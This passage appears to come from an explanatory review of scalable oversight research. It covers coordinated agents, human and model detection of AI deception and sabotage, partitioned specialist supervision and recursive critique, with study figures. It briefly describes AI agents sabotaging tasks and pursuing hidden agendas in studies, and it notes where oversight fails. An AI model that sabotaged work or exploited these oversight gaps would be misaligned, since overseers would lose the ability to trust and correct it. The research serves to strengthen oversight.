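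There is some evidence that checking across parts helps. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the rate of logical contradictions was 16.8% for agents who worked separately and 9.1% for teams whose coordinator compared the findings. Failures to use information that had already come up fell from 24.1% to 8.3%. The researchers also estimated from the agents' transcripts that errors multiplied 17.2 times with separate agents but only 4.4 times with a coordinator. These multipliers measure extra work caused by poor coordination, not wrong final results. Separate agents failed 63% of all tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% rate for a single agent. Teams with a coordinator were more consistent than separate agents, but they still failed about as often as a single agent.

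#### Judging the whole before the pieces

Whether an AI system is trying to deceive someone is another property of the whole. The gardening subtasks in the study by Xu and colleagues did not reveal it, but people who read whole conversations did better. On 60 conversations that tested for hidden agendas, a majority vote of people working alone was right 83% of the time and the model 82%. People tended to catch attempts at manipulation, while the model was better at catching technical threats. When AI agents sabotaged a task, people caught signs that resembled everyday fraud, and the model caught sabotage hidden in routine operations.

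This suggests combining a person's view of the whole with a model's view of the details, but the overseer has to decide which to believe when they disagree. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones, so it didn't help with that decision.

Shi and colleagues found the same obstacle on a larger scale. People working alone were right on 12.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got wrong, and this share was relatively large for questions about deception. Someone who always knew which answer to believe would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 65% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tried many rules for choosing between people and models, but even the best rule in each comparison did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone. They suggest asking people for their own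 judgement before showing them the model's. An overseer could apply this to divided tasks by recording her first impression of the whole before she sees any subtask answers, then looking more closely if the answers conflict with that impression.

### Asking specialists what the answer is not

When a task needs several kinds of expertise, the overseer may be able to divide the possible answers instead of the reasoning. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgements, and proposes the method for tasks that are not easy to decompose.

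Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The overseer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer in their field is right. Usually the specialist rules it out. If *q* is the share of these cases in which the model avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out, its estimated accuracy is

(*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2)

Suppose there are four possible diseases and the model avoids the excluded one 90% of the time. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A model that is wrong 30% of the time will choose the excluded disease in a third of those cases, which is 10% of all cases.

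Ruling out one answer gives the overseer less information than knowing the right one. To get an equally precise estimate, she needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many judgements, where *K* is the number of possible answers and *A* is the model's accuracy. That is about four times as many in the example above, and 71 times as many with 16 possible answers and a model that is right 20% of the time.

The experiments followed this pattern. On medical abstracts from five categories of disease, the estimate from excluded answers was 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from a sample of correct answers. On a small set of company reports from 16 industries, the two estimates were 10.8% and 19.4%, and the first had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Yin and colleagues also used such estimates to choose between automatically generated designs for AI agents, and the chosen designs did better than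 hand-made ones on three sets of questions. But they produced the specialists' judgements from known answers, so they tested the statistics and not whether real specialists can reliably rule out answers.

The method estimates how often a model is right, which helps the overseer decide whether to trust the model in general, but not whether a particular answer is right. It also assumes that specialists can recognise the cases in their own field. If they can, asking all of them would settle each question by elimination, so the method's main benefit is that the overseer needs to ask only one.

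Problems that fall between fields are harder. Yin and colleagues suggest that engineers could help locate a software fault by confirming that it does not come from their own component. But if a fault arises because two components use different units, each engineer might truthfully report that their component works as designed.

### Criticising the criticism

Another option is to leave the task whole and have people critique other people's critiques of the answer. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, start from the idea that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. They suggest that critiquing a critique may be easier still, because the first critic has already pointed out the steps that matter.

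At the first level, a person reads a question and two answers to it, writes a criticism and gives their own answer. At the next level, someone reads all of this and a second criticism, then does the same. Everyone sees the original question, so the method avoids the loss of context that comes with isolated subtasks, but everyone has to understand the whole question.

The researchers first tried this with 32 graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for people answering alone to 83% for criticisms, 91% for criticisms of criticisms and 94% one level further. Each level uses more people's work, so a fair comparison is with a vote among people who answered separately, which reached 86% with seven people. On an English test, the highest level reached 67%, compared with 57% for a vote among seven. On the other three tasks, the researchers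 stopped at criticisms of criticisms, and the advantage was smaller. On civil-service questions, for example, criticisms of criticisms reached 86%, while votes with similar total effort reached 84% or 85%, a difference of one or two questions.

The next experiment is closer to oversight. The same people judged answers and criticisms from two models, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, on questions where the models did better than the people.

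| Questions and model | People alone | Judging answers | Judging criticisms | One level further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, 7B | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, 72B | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

In 10 of the 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the model had been at the level they were judging, by up to nine percentage points. But the last level made results worse in three of the four rows, so there is little reason to expect that adding more levels would steadily improve them. The researchers had also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. An overseer should worry most about the questions it always got wrong, because a model that is consistently wrong will probably defend the same mistake in its answers and its criticisms.

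Models that replaced the people gained little from criticism. In a test that shows why, Qwen2.5 14B reached the right answer 98% of the time when both of the answers it was comparing were right, 56% when one was, and 1% when neither was. Adding another level of criticism did not help, because a critic that read two wrong criticisms was right less than 2% of the time.
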